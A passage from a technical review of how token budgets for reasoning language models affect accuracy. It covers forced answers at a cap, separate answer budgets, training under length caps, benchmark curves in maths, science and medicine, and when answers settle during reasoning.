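Prompting for an answer also uses tokens, and a fair test has to count them. *Answer Delivery Under a Shared Token Budget* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counted them on 100 GSM8K questions with a 2,048-token cap. Its prompt told the models to put the final answer in a box, a standard notation that software can find. If a model had not boxed a number after 1,984 tokens, the software inserted a nine-token cue that ended the thinking, wrote "Final answer:" and opened a box. The model then had up to 55 tokens to fill it.

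The baseline was the same system without the cue. In both versions, generation ended as soon as the model had boxed a number.

| Out of 100 questions | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the cue | 82 | 80 |
| Correct with the cue | 90 | 87 |
| No answer without the cue | 14 | 12 |
| of these, correct with the cue | 8 | 7 |
| of these, wrong with the cue | 6 | 5 |

The cue gave every question an answer, but only a little over half of the recovered answers were right, so counting only missing answers would make the problem look completely solved when it was not. The cue did not turn any correct answer into a wrong one, and average token use fell slightly. A second run with a different random seed gave gains of 7 and 10 questions.

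The gain did not come only from finding answers already in the text. When Chang and colleagues used a program to take the last number from replies without a boxed number, it found only one more correct answer per model. They leave open whether the cue brings out a result the model has already reached or changes its reasoning. The samples are small, and GSM8K is easy enough that many traces are close to a solution after 2,000 tokens.

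### Separate budgets for reasoning and answer

Another repair gives the reasoning and the answer separate budgets. IRIS, a method by Nie and colleagues, does this without extra training. The model first tries the question with thinking off, and IRIS accepts the answer if the model finishes within a short limit. Otherwise, the model thinks up to a larger limit. If that limit cuts off the trace, a new non-thinking pass reads the partial trace and writes the answer with its own budget.

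On MATH-500 with up to 2,048 thinking tokens, IRIS scored 67.2%, compared with 55.0% for the same procedure without the final answer pass. The separate answer budget recovered the accuracy lost to truncation, but thinking still wasn't worthwhile, because Qwen3-8B with thinking off and a 2,048-token cap scored 68.4% and used 585 tokens per question instead of 1,573.

With 4,096 thinking tokens, IRIS reached 74.0% accuracy, above both ordinary thinking (71.0%) and non-thinking mode (68.6%). A version with a longer answer budget and a retry reached 78.8%. That is close to the 76.6% the model gets from a majority vote over five non-thinking solutions, which uses about the same number of generated tokens. IRIS also has to process the partial trace again, which adds about 1,300 input tokens per question to the 2,645 it generates.

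The separate answer pass works partly because it stops the model from reasoning. On 64 MATH-500 problems that the model had not finished after 4,096 tokens, the answer pass got 68.8% right, while searching the cut-off text for an answer got 37.5%. Another 512 thinking tokens would have helped little, because almost none of those traces were close to finishing.

A very short partial trace can be worse than no trace. On GSM8K, Nie and colleagues let Qwen3-8B think for 256 tokens, then gave it up to 256 more to answer with thinking off. It scored 67.6%, above the 18.0% it got when thinking and answer shared 256 tokens, but below the 87.0% it got in the same experiment with no thinking and a 256-token cap. The two passes together averaged 263 tokens, so the answer pass wrote only about eight. The model apparently answered straight from the partial trace instead of working out the solution, which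 it does when it has no trace.

In another test, Nie and colleagues reserved half of a 512-token cap for the answer. Accuracy was 56.0%, the same as without the reservation, which they take as evidence that short reasoning is too poor to help even when the answer has room. However, the two runs also had the same average length and reached the cap equally often. The reservation may never have taken effect, so the test provides little evidence either way.

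Operators can also train a model for separate budgets. According to Nie and colleagues, a method called Elastic Reasoning does this with reinforcement learning.

### Training a model to finish inside a cap

Training can make the reasoning itself shorter, which forced answers and separate budgets cannot do. *Budget Internalization* studies what happens when developers cap the length of each reply during reinforcement learning, as they often do to save money. The model writes eight replies to each training question, earning a reward of 1 for each correct reply and 0 for each wrong or cut-off one. The main training set is competition mathematics, on which Qwen3.5-4B normally writes a median of about 19,000 tokens. With a cap of 8k tokens, 79% of its replies would be cut off and earn 0, so training favours short solutions.

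Training with a 4k-token cap raised AIME accuracy at 4k by 34.8 points, about four times the gain from forced answers. With 64k tokens available, however, the same model was 30.2 points less accurate than before training, and its replies averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 before. Gemma and Nemotron models of similar size also became more accurate at the cap and less accurate above it.

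Stopping early does not fully explain the loss in accuracy. When the software forced the trained model to continue with "Wait" up to four times, the model wrote about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem at the 64k cap, but its accuracy did not change.

The researchers then varied the training to find the cause of the loss. The table shows AIME accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B. The reinforcement learning runs used an 8k cap.

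| Training | Accuracy at 8k | Accuracy at 64k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Standard, no reward for cut-off replies | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Extra penalty for replies close to the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Cut-off replies left out of the update | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Forced answer for cut-off replies | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Strong pull towards the original model | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| Standard, on easier questions (GSM8K) | 20.7% | 72.0% |
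| Fine-tuning on its own naturally short traces | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on traces cut at 4k, with forced answers | 18.5% | 40.4% |

No version kept both the gain at 8k and the original accuracy at 64k. Forcing answers during training preserved the model's long reasoning but removed the gain, probably because a long reply could still earn a reward, so the model had little reason to shorten it. Fine-tuning on artificially cut traces lowered accuracy at 64k the most, but fine-tuning on traces of similar length that had ended naturally did not lower it. Short traces therefore seem harmless as training data if the model had finished reasoning.

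Reasoning effort settings, which developers also train into models, involve a milder version of this trade-off. Carlon and colleagues stopped gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b after 512 thinking tokens and forced an answer from any trace still running. Low or medium effort was 2.8 to 19.0 points more accurate than high effort, mainly because more of the lower-effort traces had already finished. When neither the lower-effort nor the high-effort trace had finished, the differences were small and went in both directions. High effort could still be more accurate when the model had enough tokens to finish. Unlike a model trained to a fixed cap, gpt-oss lets the user choose the effort level for each request.

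How much accuracy a model loses when trained to a cap also depends on how much long reasoning a benchmark requires. On GPQA-Diamond with 64k tokens available, the Qwen model trained to an 8k cap was only 2.2 points less accurate than the original, and its average reply shrank from about 11,200 tokens to 4,600.

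## Accuracy under fixed budgets in maths, commonsense and graduate-level science

The loss of accuracy under a fixed budget depends heavily on the subject. With 1,500 thinking tokens and a forced answer, seven recent models lost an average of one point on medical exam questions and 15 points on graduate-level science. The kind of limit also matters, because scores under a hard cap mostly reflect how many traces finish, while scores with forced answers also reflect what the model had worked out by the limit.

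### A plateau in maths at 256 tokens

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, tested R1-Qwen-7B with fixed budgets of 256 to 4,096 thinking tokens on 200 problems each from GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME contests of 1983 to 2024. When the model reached its budget, the decoder inserted the end-of-thinking marker and let the model reply. The "uncapped" run had only a 10,000-token ceiling. They then looked for the smallest budget that kept at least 95% of the uncapped accuracy, with every larger budget also doing so.

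| Benchmark | Uncapped accuracy | Smallest sufficient budget | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.0% | 256 tokens | 256 to 512 |
| MATH-500 | 62.5% | 256 tokens | 256 to 4,096 |
| AIME | 59.5% | None up to 4,096 | – |

Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 barely changed as the thinking budget rose above 256 tokens. Oladri and colleagues conclude that 256 thinking tokens are enough for routine maths, which is a broader claim than their experiment supports.

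On GSM8K, the budget rarely cuts a trace short. Dong and colleagues measured a mean natural length of only 189 thinking tokens for this model, so most traces finish before 256 tokens. A related model, R1-Llama-8B, shows a similar early plateau. Nie and colleagues measured its GSM8K accuracy at 59.6% with a 512-token cap and 63.8% with a 1,024-token cap, by which point almost every trace had finished.

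On MATH-500, R1-Qwen-7B's natural length averages 2,767 tokens, so a 256-token budget must cut most traces. But the budget limits only the thinking phase, and the model could still write a full solution in its visible reply after the end-of-thinking marker, as it often does on GSM8K. Total tokens may therefore have fallen much less than thinking tokens.

R1-Llama-8B, whose natural length on MATH-500 is similar, kept improving with larger budgets when it had no room to reason in the reply. Nie and colleagues capped its total output and gave unfinished traces only 32 more tokens to state an answer. Its accuracy was 28.4% with a cap of 1,024 tokens, 40.2% with 2,048 and 49.0% with 4,096. The models differ, but the contrast suggests that the other model's flat curve comes at least partly from reasoning that moved into the reply.

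The uncapped scores are also low, which makes 95% of them easier to reach. Ringel and colleagues got 88.8% from R1-Qwen-7B on a revised version of GSM8K, compared with 74.0% here. Oladri and colleagues used greedy decoding, which DeepSeek advises against for these models because it can cause repetitive output. On MATH-500, the sufficiency test allows a loss of only six problems out of 200, and the confidence interval for the sufficient budget covers the whole range they tried, from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

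### Why the AIME never settles

No budget up to 4,096 tokens was enough on the AIME. In the uncapped run, the model finished 113 of the 200 traces, using about 4,100 tokens on average, and got 96.5% of those problems right. The other 87 traces reached the 10,000-token ceiling unfinished, and 11.5% of their answers were correct.

The unfinished traces account for about two thirds of all the tokens in the run. Oladri and colleagues put the waste at 43.5% of compute, but that figure is the share of problems with unfinished traces, and each unfinished trace is more than twice as long as a finished one.

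Difficulty explains only part of the split between finished and unfinished traces. AIME problems get harder through each contest, but a problem's position explained less than 19% of the variation in whether its trace finished. On the last five problems of each contest, all 18 finished traces were correct and all 41 unfinished ones were wrong. The pattern was the same on the 30 problems from 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended. All 11 finished traces were correct and all 19 unfinished ones were wrong.

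A simple cause of the missing plateau is that successful traces averaged about 4,100 tokens, so even the largest budget cut off attempts at many problems that the model would have solved. Oladri and colleagues attribute the missing plateau to these endless traces, which they argue lower the score at any budget. This cannot fully explain it, because the endless traces also lower the uncapped reference score.

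Recognising endless traces early could save most of the wasted tokens. Oladri and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's internal activations to predict which traces would finish. The best reached an AUC of 0.61 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), which they consider too weak for practical use.

### A maths curve that keeps rising

Another model has a very different accuracy curve on the same benchmark. In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) study quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. To find out whether their compressed models fail by reasoning badly or by never finishing, they forced Qwen3-1.7B to answer all 500 MATH-500 problems at budgets of 1k to 16k tokens. The last column of the table shows results when the model could write up to 32k tokens with no forced answer.

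| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k, not forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits per weight | 74.2% | 77.0% | 82.4% | 86.0% | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| ThinkBit, about 2 bits, after recalibration | 40.4% | 43.2% | 44.4% | 44.6% | 45.2% | 40.6% |
| Simpler method, about 2 bits | 33.6% | 34.6% | 36.6% | 31.0% | 28.8% | 26.6% |
| Publicly available 2-bit file (Q2_K) | 41.4% | 41.8% | 43.2% | 40.4% | 41.4% | 27.8% |

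The original model gained 15.8 points between 1k and 16k tokens. Its smallest sufficient budget by Oladri and colleagues' 95% criterion is 8k, 32 times the one they found for R1-Qwen-7B. Both experiments used greedy decoding and limited only the thinking, so neither choice alone explains the gap.

The compressed versions have the same architecture as the original and started from the same trained weights, yet their curves are nearly flat. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model cannot use more reasoning, even though the problems need it. In a separate test with random sampling, the original finished 99.2% of its traces and got 91.9% of the finished ones right. The recalibrated ThinkBit model finished 88.0% and got 53.9% of those right, so extra tokens mostly lengthened reasoning that was going wrong.

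R1-Qwen-7B lies between the two, with 62.5% on its MATH-500 sample. It may have gained little from longer thinking because it was already close to the limit of what it could solve under greedy decoding, or because it worked through much of the problem in the reply. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither implies that competition maths needs only 256 tokens of reasoning.

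Forcing a model prone to loops to answer at a token limit can raise its accuracy. The publicly available 2-bit file scored 43.2% when forced to answer at 4k tokens and 27.8% when left to run. The version made with the simpler method lost accuracy with every increase in budget beyond 4k. Muennighoff and colleagues saw a much smaller gain when they limited s1-32B to about 30,000 tokens.

### Maths under a hard cap

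Hard caps start much lower. On MATH-500, Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with a cap on total output.

| Cap on total output | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 4.2% | 6.2% | 18.0% | 44.0% |
| Thinking off | 16.6% | 40.6% | 59.8% | 64.4% |

With 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 18.0%, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 74.2% with a 1k budget and a forced answer. The smaller model's reply also did not count towards its budget. With a gap this large, scores for "1,000 tokens" from different papers are of little use for comparing models unless the papers use the same kind of limit.

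These runs used a different type of GPU from the MATH-500 comparison in the previous section, and their 2,048-token scores are 11 points lower with thinking on and 4 points lower with thinking off. In both comparisons, scores were lower with thinking on than with it off, but the individual scores are uncertain by several points.

### Commonsense and everyday reasoning

Outside maths and science, Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on five BIG-Bench Hard tasks totalling 1,187 questions. The model had to evaluate true-or-false expressions, judge what caused an event, work out dates, put five objects in order from clues, and track objects that people swap. All runs used a hard cap.

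With 256 tokens, the model scored 16.6% overall with thinking on and 49.9% with thinking off. The overall score with thinking on overtook the score with thinking off between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, but this crossover is an average over very different tasks.

| Task | Thinking off, 2,048 tokens | Thinking on, 2,048 tokens | Smallest tested cap at which thinking led |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 85.6% | 98.0% | 1,024 |
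| Working out dates | 52.8% | 82.4% | 1,024 |
| Ordering five objects | 78.4% | 86.8% | 2,048 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 94.8% | 99.2% | 2,048 |
| Judging causes | About 60% | About 56% | None |

A low token cap can greatly understate a model's accuracy with thinking on. In tracking swapped objects with a 256-token cap, the model got 88.8% right with thinking off and 0.8% with thinking on, but accuracy with thinking reached nearly 100% at 2,048 tokens. A longer trace can add little on this task because the direct solution is short and nearly always right. Thinking helped more on the date questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% at 1,024 tokens to 82.4% at 2,048, while direct answers scored about 53% at both caps.

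The tasks on which thinking helped consist of small steps that the model can carry out and check. Judging causes, the closest of the five tasks to commonsense, is different. Each yes-or-no question describes a situation and asks whether a typical person would say that one thing caused another. Based on the published totals, the model scored about 56% with thinking and 60% without, a difference of seven questions out of 187. Neither score is far above the 50% expected from guessing.

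Nie and colleagues suggest that traces on this task are especially long and so are cut off more often. The results support this, as the gap by which thinking trailed shrank from 25.7 points at 256 tokens to 3.7 at 2,048. But longer reasoning may also help little with questions about ordinary human judgement, which require no calculation. Tests with a higher cap would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

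This is limited evidence about commonsense because it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding and a cap of at most 2,048 tokens, and only one of the five tasks depends mainly on everyday judgement. It doesn't include a curve for CommonsenseQA or similar benchmarks. Still, the results suggest that operators should not turn reasoning on by default for commonsense questions when the cap is low.

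### Graduate-level science and medicine

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test with forced answers, in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*. In September and October 2026 they tested seven models: DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, Qwen3.8 Flash, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.3 Flash and gpt-oss-120b. They used five multiple-choice benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA (285 graduate-level disciplines), MedQA (medical exam questions) and MedXpertQA (harder questions that test specialist medical knowledge).

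Each full trace was generated once, and the saved copy was then cut at budgets from 500 to 64,000 tokens. If a trace finished within the budget, the model's own answer counted. Otherwise, the model was given the partial trace and asked to answer immediately. The table compares the full run with a 1,500-token budget, averaged over the seven models.

| Benchmark | Full run | Forced answer at 1,500 | Loss in points | Traces finished by 1,500 |
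|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 88.3% | 72.9% | 15.4 | 36% |
| SuperGPQA | 66.3% | 59.7% | 6.6 | 50% |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.1% | 84.3% | 1.8 | 73% |
| MedXpertQA | 48.9% | 47.5% | 1.4 | 36% |
| MedQA | 95.1% | 94.1% | 1.0 | 80% |

The number of cut traces does not fully explain these losses. The models finished only 36% of their traces within 1,500 tokens on both GPQA-Diamond and MedXpertQA, but accuracy fell by 15.4 points on GPQA-Diamond and 1.4 on MedXpertQA. If the whole loss came from questions with cut traces, accuracy on those questions fell by about 24 points on GPQA-Diamond and 2 on MedXpertQA.

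Cutting reasoning short lowers accuracy only if the missing part would have changed the answer, which was rarely the case on MedXpertQA. The models kept writing, often for thousands of tokens, but scored under 50% even without a limit. Many of these questions probably depend on knowing a particular medical fact, which more tokens cannot supply. GPQA-Diamond questions more often require a derivation or a calculation, so a model that stops halfway may have no basis for choosing between the options.

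Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna fit this account. Wang and colleagues ran it on shared subsets of the questions at four reasoning effort levels, without cutting its reasoning short.

| Effort level | GPQA-Diamond accuracy | Output tokens per question | MedXpertQA accuracy | Output tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 123 | 42.4% | 69 |
| Low | 85.1% | 559 | 53.4% | 331 |
| Medium | 88.1% | 1,207 | 53.2% | 593 |
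| High | 88.1% | 2,006 | 53.0% | 924 |

Reasoning adds 23 points on GPQA-Diamond and 11 on MedXpertQA, where low effort is enough for the full gain. The table also suggests that models do better with a short planned trace than with a long one cut short. Luna scored 85.1% on GPQA-Diamond with an average of 559 output tokens, while the seven other models averaged 72.9% when their traces were cut at 1,500 tokens. Luna is a different model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning. But Carlon and colleagues found that lower effort had an advantage within the gpt-oss models when they stopped traces early.

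Within a subject, the effect of a fixed budget also depends on difficulty. Wang and colleagues found that, compared with full runs on SuperGPQA, forcing an answer at 1,500 tokens lowered accuracy from 69.1% to 67.5% on questions officially rated easy, from 67.7% to 63.1% on medium ones and from 61.0% to 45.4% on hard ones. Nearly all the hard questions were in science or engineering. An operator who tests a budget on a mixed sample can easily miss the loss on hard questions, because easier questions dilute it in the average.

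The natural length of GPQA-Diamond traces also differs greatly between models, with a median of 852 tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6,089 for Qwen3.8 Flash. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished 59% of these traces within 1,500 tokens, while Qwen3.7 Plus finished only 19%. The same budget therefore shortens some models' traces much more than others'.

Averaged over all five benchmarks, the accuracy loss at 1,500 tokens ranged from 2.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 10.1 for gpt-oss-120b. Some of this spread may come from how the software asked for the answer. Five models received a new request, with thinking switched off, that showed them their own partial reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.3 Flash, the software instead closed the thinking phase, wrote "Answer:" and took the next letter. GLM-5.3 Flash lost a more typical 5.5 points with this procedure, so the procedure alone does not explain why gpt-oss-120b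 lost by far the most.

### Letting a separate model answer

Wang and colleagues also had a different model, Jev, answer from each cut trace. Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, reads a question with a fixed list of options and assigns each option a probability in a single step, without writing any text. This makes it fast and cheap to run. For each cut trace, it received the question, the options and about the last 1,000 thinking tokens.

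The table gives the average over all 35 model-benchmark pairs. With either method, traces that finished within the budget kept the original model's answer. The full runs averaged 76.9%.

| Thinking budget | Forced answer | Jev reads the cut trace | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 68.0% | +14.6 |
| 500 | 65.5% | 73.9% | +8.4 |
| 1,000 | 70.1% | 75.2% | +5.1 |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 75.8% | +4.1 |
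| 2,000 | 73.1% | 76.3% | +3.2 |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 76.5% | +1.5 |
| 8,000 | 76.2% | 76.6% | +0.4 |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 77.0% | +0.2 |
| 32,000 | 77.2% | 77.1% | −0.1 |
| 64,000 | 77.1% | 77.2% | +0.1 |

Forced answers reach most of the full run's accuracy by 4,000 tokens. At the largest budgets they are slightly more accurate than the full run, because a few traces in the full run never produced an answer and count as wrong.

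Jev's accuracy advantage is largest when the budget is small. At 1,500 tokens it was 4.1 points across all questions and 8.6 points on questions whose traces were cut. Jev was significantly more accurate in 17 of 35 comparisons and significantly less accurate in none, after correction for multiple comparisons. Reasoning plus Jev also cost slightly less, at 34.5% of the cost of the full run compared with 38.3% for a forced answer, because it costs more for the original model to reread its trace than for Jev to read it.

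Much of this advantage comes from what Jev already knows. With no trace, it scored 68.0%, more than the reasoning models scored when forced to answer after 500 tokens of thought. On GPQA-Diamond, Jev alone scored 78.3%, above the 72.9% the reasoning models scored when forced to answer at 1,500 tokens. Combining the two raised accuracy to about 82%, 6 points below the full run. The benchmarks are public, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the questions in training. A system that relies on Jev could therefore do worse on new questions.

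Accuracy rose much less when Wang and colleagues replaced Jev with GPT-6 Luna, which read the same excerpts and chose an option without reasoning. At 1,500 tokens, Luna scored 72.9% through one interface and 72.5% through another, about one percentage point above the forced answers. To check whether Jev benefited from seeing only the end of the trace, they gave Jev and the original model the same final 1,000 tokens of each of 6,500 cut traces. Jev scored 65.0% and the original model 57.0%, so the length of the excerpt did not explain Jev's advantage.

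In a separate analysis, Wang and colleagues examined where in a trace the useful reasoning occurs. They cut every trace at a given fraction of its length and compared Jev's answer with the one it gave from the question alone. The first tenth of the trace raised Jev's accuracy by 8.6 points on MedXpertQA but lowered it by 0.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, where the full trace raised it by 10.9 points. Useful reasoning therefore appeared almost immediately on the specialist medical questions and late on graduate-level science. This is consistent with the much larger loss that a low budget causes on GPQA-Diamond.

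Partial reasoning can also introduce errors. Across all benchmarks, reading the first tenth of a trace corrected 6.2% of Jev's answers and turned 3.7% from right to wrong. These cuts require knowing a trace's full length in advance, so they help explain the results but cannot serve as a stopping rule.

### Rankings that change with the cap

A token cap can change which model scores highest if the models' replies differ in natural length. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested this in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, using four open-weight models and seven hard caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Qwen-3 32B and gpt-oss-20b reason before they answer, while Meta's Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.3 70B write an ordinary reply. Replies cut off by the cap counted as wrong.

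The table shows the leading model at four of the caps.

| Benchmark | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.3 70B, 62.4% | gpt-oss-20b, 79.2% | gpt-oss-20b, 92.3% | gpt-oss-20b, 94.9% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.3 70B, 21.3% | Llama-3.3 70B, 49.4% | Llama-3.3 70B, 63.3% | gpt-oss-20b, 70.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Llama-3 8B, 7.1% | Llama-3 8B, 21.2% | Llama-3.3 70B, 40.9% | gpt-oss-20b, 51.0% |

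The leader clearly changed on GSM8K, where Llama-3.3 70B led gpt-oss-20b by nearly 14 points at 256 tokens, but gpt-oss-20b was 12 points ahead of the next model at 1,024 tokens. The final changes of leader on the other two benchmarks could be due to chance. On GPQA-Diamond at 4,096 tokens, for example, gpt-oss-20b beat Llama-3.3 70B by 51.0% to 50.0%, or two questions out of 198.

The smallest model, Llama-3 8B, leads on GPQA-Diamond at low token caps, but its scores are below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. With 512 tokens, it scored 21.2%. It leads because it finishes its replies sooner than the other models, not because it knows more science. The ranking at such a cap roughly follows how short each model's replies are.

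Truncation affected Qwen-3 32B most. Even a 4,096-token cap cut off 59.7% of its GPQA-Diamond replies, compared with 0.5% for Llama-3.3 70B. Cut-off replies count as wrong, so Qwen-3 32B could not score above 40.3%. The high cut-off rate is unsurprising, since Dong and colleagues measured a mean natural length of 4,943 tokens for the model's replies on this benchmark.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson compared the models only on questions that all four had finished, to separate reasoning from brevity. On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B came first in this comparison with 86.7%, although gpt-oss-20b leads in the full results. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-20b still led Qwen-3 32B, 85.9% to 64.8%, but all four models had finished only 71 questions. Those questions were also easier than average, as questions that every model finishes tend to be.

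Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that models sometimes answered correctly under one cap and wrongly under a larger one. These reversals remained after they excluded cut-off replies, affecting up to 19.1% of GPQA-Diamond questions for one model. They interpret the reversals as overthinking, but this is unlikely because, with greedy decoding, a reply that finishes within 512 tokens should be the same under a cap of 1,024.

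The reversals more probably come from small numerical differences between runs. Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B twice with greedy decoding on the same 200 MATH-500 problems, with thinking off and the same cap. On 29 problems, one run was right and the other wrong. Such random variation would also explain why only one of the four models reversed its answer on at least 86% of the affected questions.

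Forced answers change model rankings less. In Wang and colleagues' results, averaged over the five benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b came last and MiniMax M3 second to last, both in full runs and with answers forced at 1,500 tokens. The top five changed order, but their full-run scores were within 1.5 points of one another. When every model has to answer, one that reasons at length loses the benefit of its later reasoning but still gets credit for what it has worked out.

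### The curves side by side

The table brings together the main curves. A dash means the study gives no figure for that budget. Nearly equal budgets, such as 500 and 512 tokens or 1,000 and 1,024, share a column.

| Benchmark and model | 256 | 512 | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard cap** | | | | | | | |
| GSM8K, gpt-oss-20b | 48.6% | 79.2% | 92.3% | – | 94.9% | – | – |
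| MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b | – | 30.0% | 48.2% | – | 70.8% | – | – |
| GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-20b | – | – | 27.8% | – | 51.0% | – | – |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 4.2% | 6.2% | 18.0% | 44.0% | 71.0% | – | – |
| BIG-Bench Hard, Qwen3-8B | 16.6% | 45.8% | 73.6% | 86.0% | – | – | – |
| **Forced answer** | | | | | | | |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B | – | – | 74.2% | 77.0% | 82.4% | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| Five science and knowledge benchmarks, seven models | – | 65.5% | 70.1% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

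The 4k figure for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 comes from a different type of GPU than the rest of its row, so the jump from 2k to 4k is probably smaller than it looks.

Accuracy rises with the budget on all of these curves, but each extra token eventually adds less. On the five science and knowledge benchmarks, doubling the budget from 500 tokens adds 4.6 points, and the next three doublings add 3.0, 1.9 and 1.2. On MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B still gains about 4 points from each doubling between 2k and 16k, but each doubling takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. Going from 1k to 2k adds 2.8 points for 1,000 extra tokens, while going from 8k to 16k adds 4.0 points for 8,000.

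The hard-cap curves are far steeper because they start near zero and rise mostly as more traces finish within the budget. Forced-answer curves start at the model's accuracy without reasoning. For the seven models, that was already 53.4%, and additional budget could add at most 24 points.

Accuracy also levels off at larger budgets on harder material. With a 1,024-token cap, gpt-oss-20b reached 97% of its 4,096-token accuracy on GSM8K, but only 68% on MATH-500 and 55% on GPQA-Diamond. An average over subjects is therefore a poor basis for choosing a budget. Forcing an answer at 2,000 tokens keeps 95% of full accuracy across the five science and knowledge benchmarks combined. At 1,500 tokens, the share is 99% on MedQA and 83% on GPQA-Diamond.

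## When the answer settles during reasoning

Adaptive stopping is meant to save the tokens that a model writes after it has reached its final answer. It can save more when answers settle earlier, but the risk of stopping too soon depends on whether software can distinguish a settled answer from one that the model is about to change.

### First correct and settled answers

An answer has settled when every later probe returns the same answer, including the probe at the end of the trace. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, probe finished traces at up to 40 points each. Let a(k) be the provisional answer at point k, K the last point before the end, and a(T) the answer at the end of the trace. The answer at point j has settled if

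E(a(j), a(T)) × E(a(j+1), a(T)) × … × E(a(K), a(T)) = 1,

where E is 1 if two answers are mathematically equal and 0 if they are not. One later disagreement makes the whole product 0.

A model can reach the correct answer before its answer settles. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-4B solves a pie-chart problem whose answer is 107 degrees. A probe at 1,235 tokens returns 107, a later one returns 106, and every probe from 1,573 tokens onward returns 107, so the answer settles at 1,573. Stopping at 1,235 tokens would have given the right answer, but only someone with the answer key could have known to stop there and not when the model answered 106.

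A settled answer can also be wrong if the model repeats the same mistake until the end. Stopping early in that case does not reduce accuracy, because the remaining reasoning would not have corrected the answer.

The definition of when an answer settles relies on probes later in the trace, so nobody can apply it while the model is still reasoning. A stopping rule has to predict from the trace so far whether the answer will change.

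### How early answers settle

On MATH-500, 87.8% of Qwen3-4B's traces contain an early correct answer that every later probe repeats. In these traces, the median settling point is 21.1% of the way through. Brown and colleagues also measured this on two other models and with a higher token limit. The table's last column shows the mean length if someone with the answer key stopped each trace where its correct answer settled and let the other traces finish.

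| Model and token limit | Traces with an early settled correct answer | Median settling point | Mean tokens, full trace | Mean tokens, stopped in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 8k | 87.8% | 21% | 4,151 | 1,704 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8k | 85.4% | 19% | 4,396 | 1,776 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, 8k | 83.6% | 32% | 2,937 | 1,535 |
| Qwen3-4B, 16k | 87.6% | 20% | 4,809 | 2,065 |

Stopping each trace when its answer settles, a point known only in hindsight, would save 59% of Qwen3-4B's tokens at the 8k limit. This is less than the nearly 80% that the median settling point of 21% might suggest, because some answers settle late and traces without an early settled answer run to the end.

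Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, found that answers settled much later. They probed R1-Qwen-32B after every sentence and recorded the share of sentences generated before its answer stopped changing. On maths, answers typically settled after about 60% of the sentences. The most common share was around 80% on GSM8K and MATH-500 and 90% on GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 AIME. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it was close to zero.

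Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 21%. Liu and Wang counted sentences instead of tokens and included questions the model got wrong. Probing after every sentence also gives more chances to catch a brief late change, which makes the settling point later. R1-Qwen-32B also wrote an average of 1,959 tokens per MATH-500 problem, less than half as many as Qwen3-4B, so it probably spent a smaller share of each trace checking a finished result.

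How early the answer settles, as a share of the trace, depends on how long the model continues after solving the problem. Dong and colleagues found that the answer settled after a median of 768 tokens on MATH-500 for both R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, although Qwen3-8B's traces are over 50% longer on average.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked for answers stated in the models' reasoning, without using probes. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks. A separate language model marked every place where a trace stated a possible answer, and human raters accepted 94% of the marks in a sample. The text after the first stated answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Over 90% of the later passages confirmed the previous answer, and the share that corrected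 a wrong answer was mostly below 2%.

The models stated their first answer later on AIME problems than on MATH-500 problems and rechecked it less often, so a smaller share of the trace can be cut on harder problems.

### Late answers in graduate-level science

Dong and colleagues measured settling points in tokens on several benchmarks. They included only questions the model answered correctly with full reasoning, and counted an answer as settled from the first checkpoint after which every probe was correct. The table shows how many thinking tokens it took for half and nine in ten of these answers to settle.

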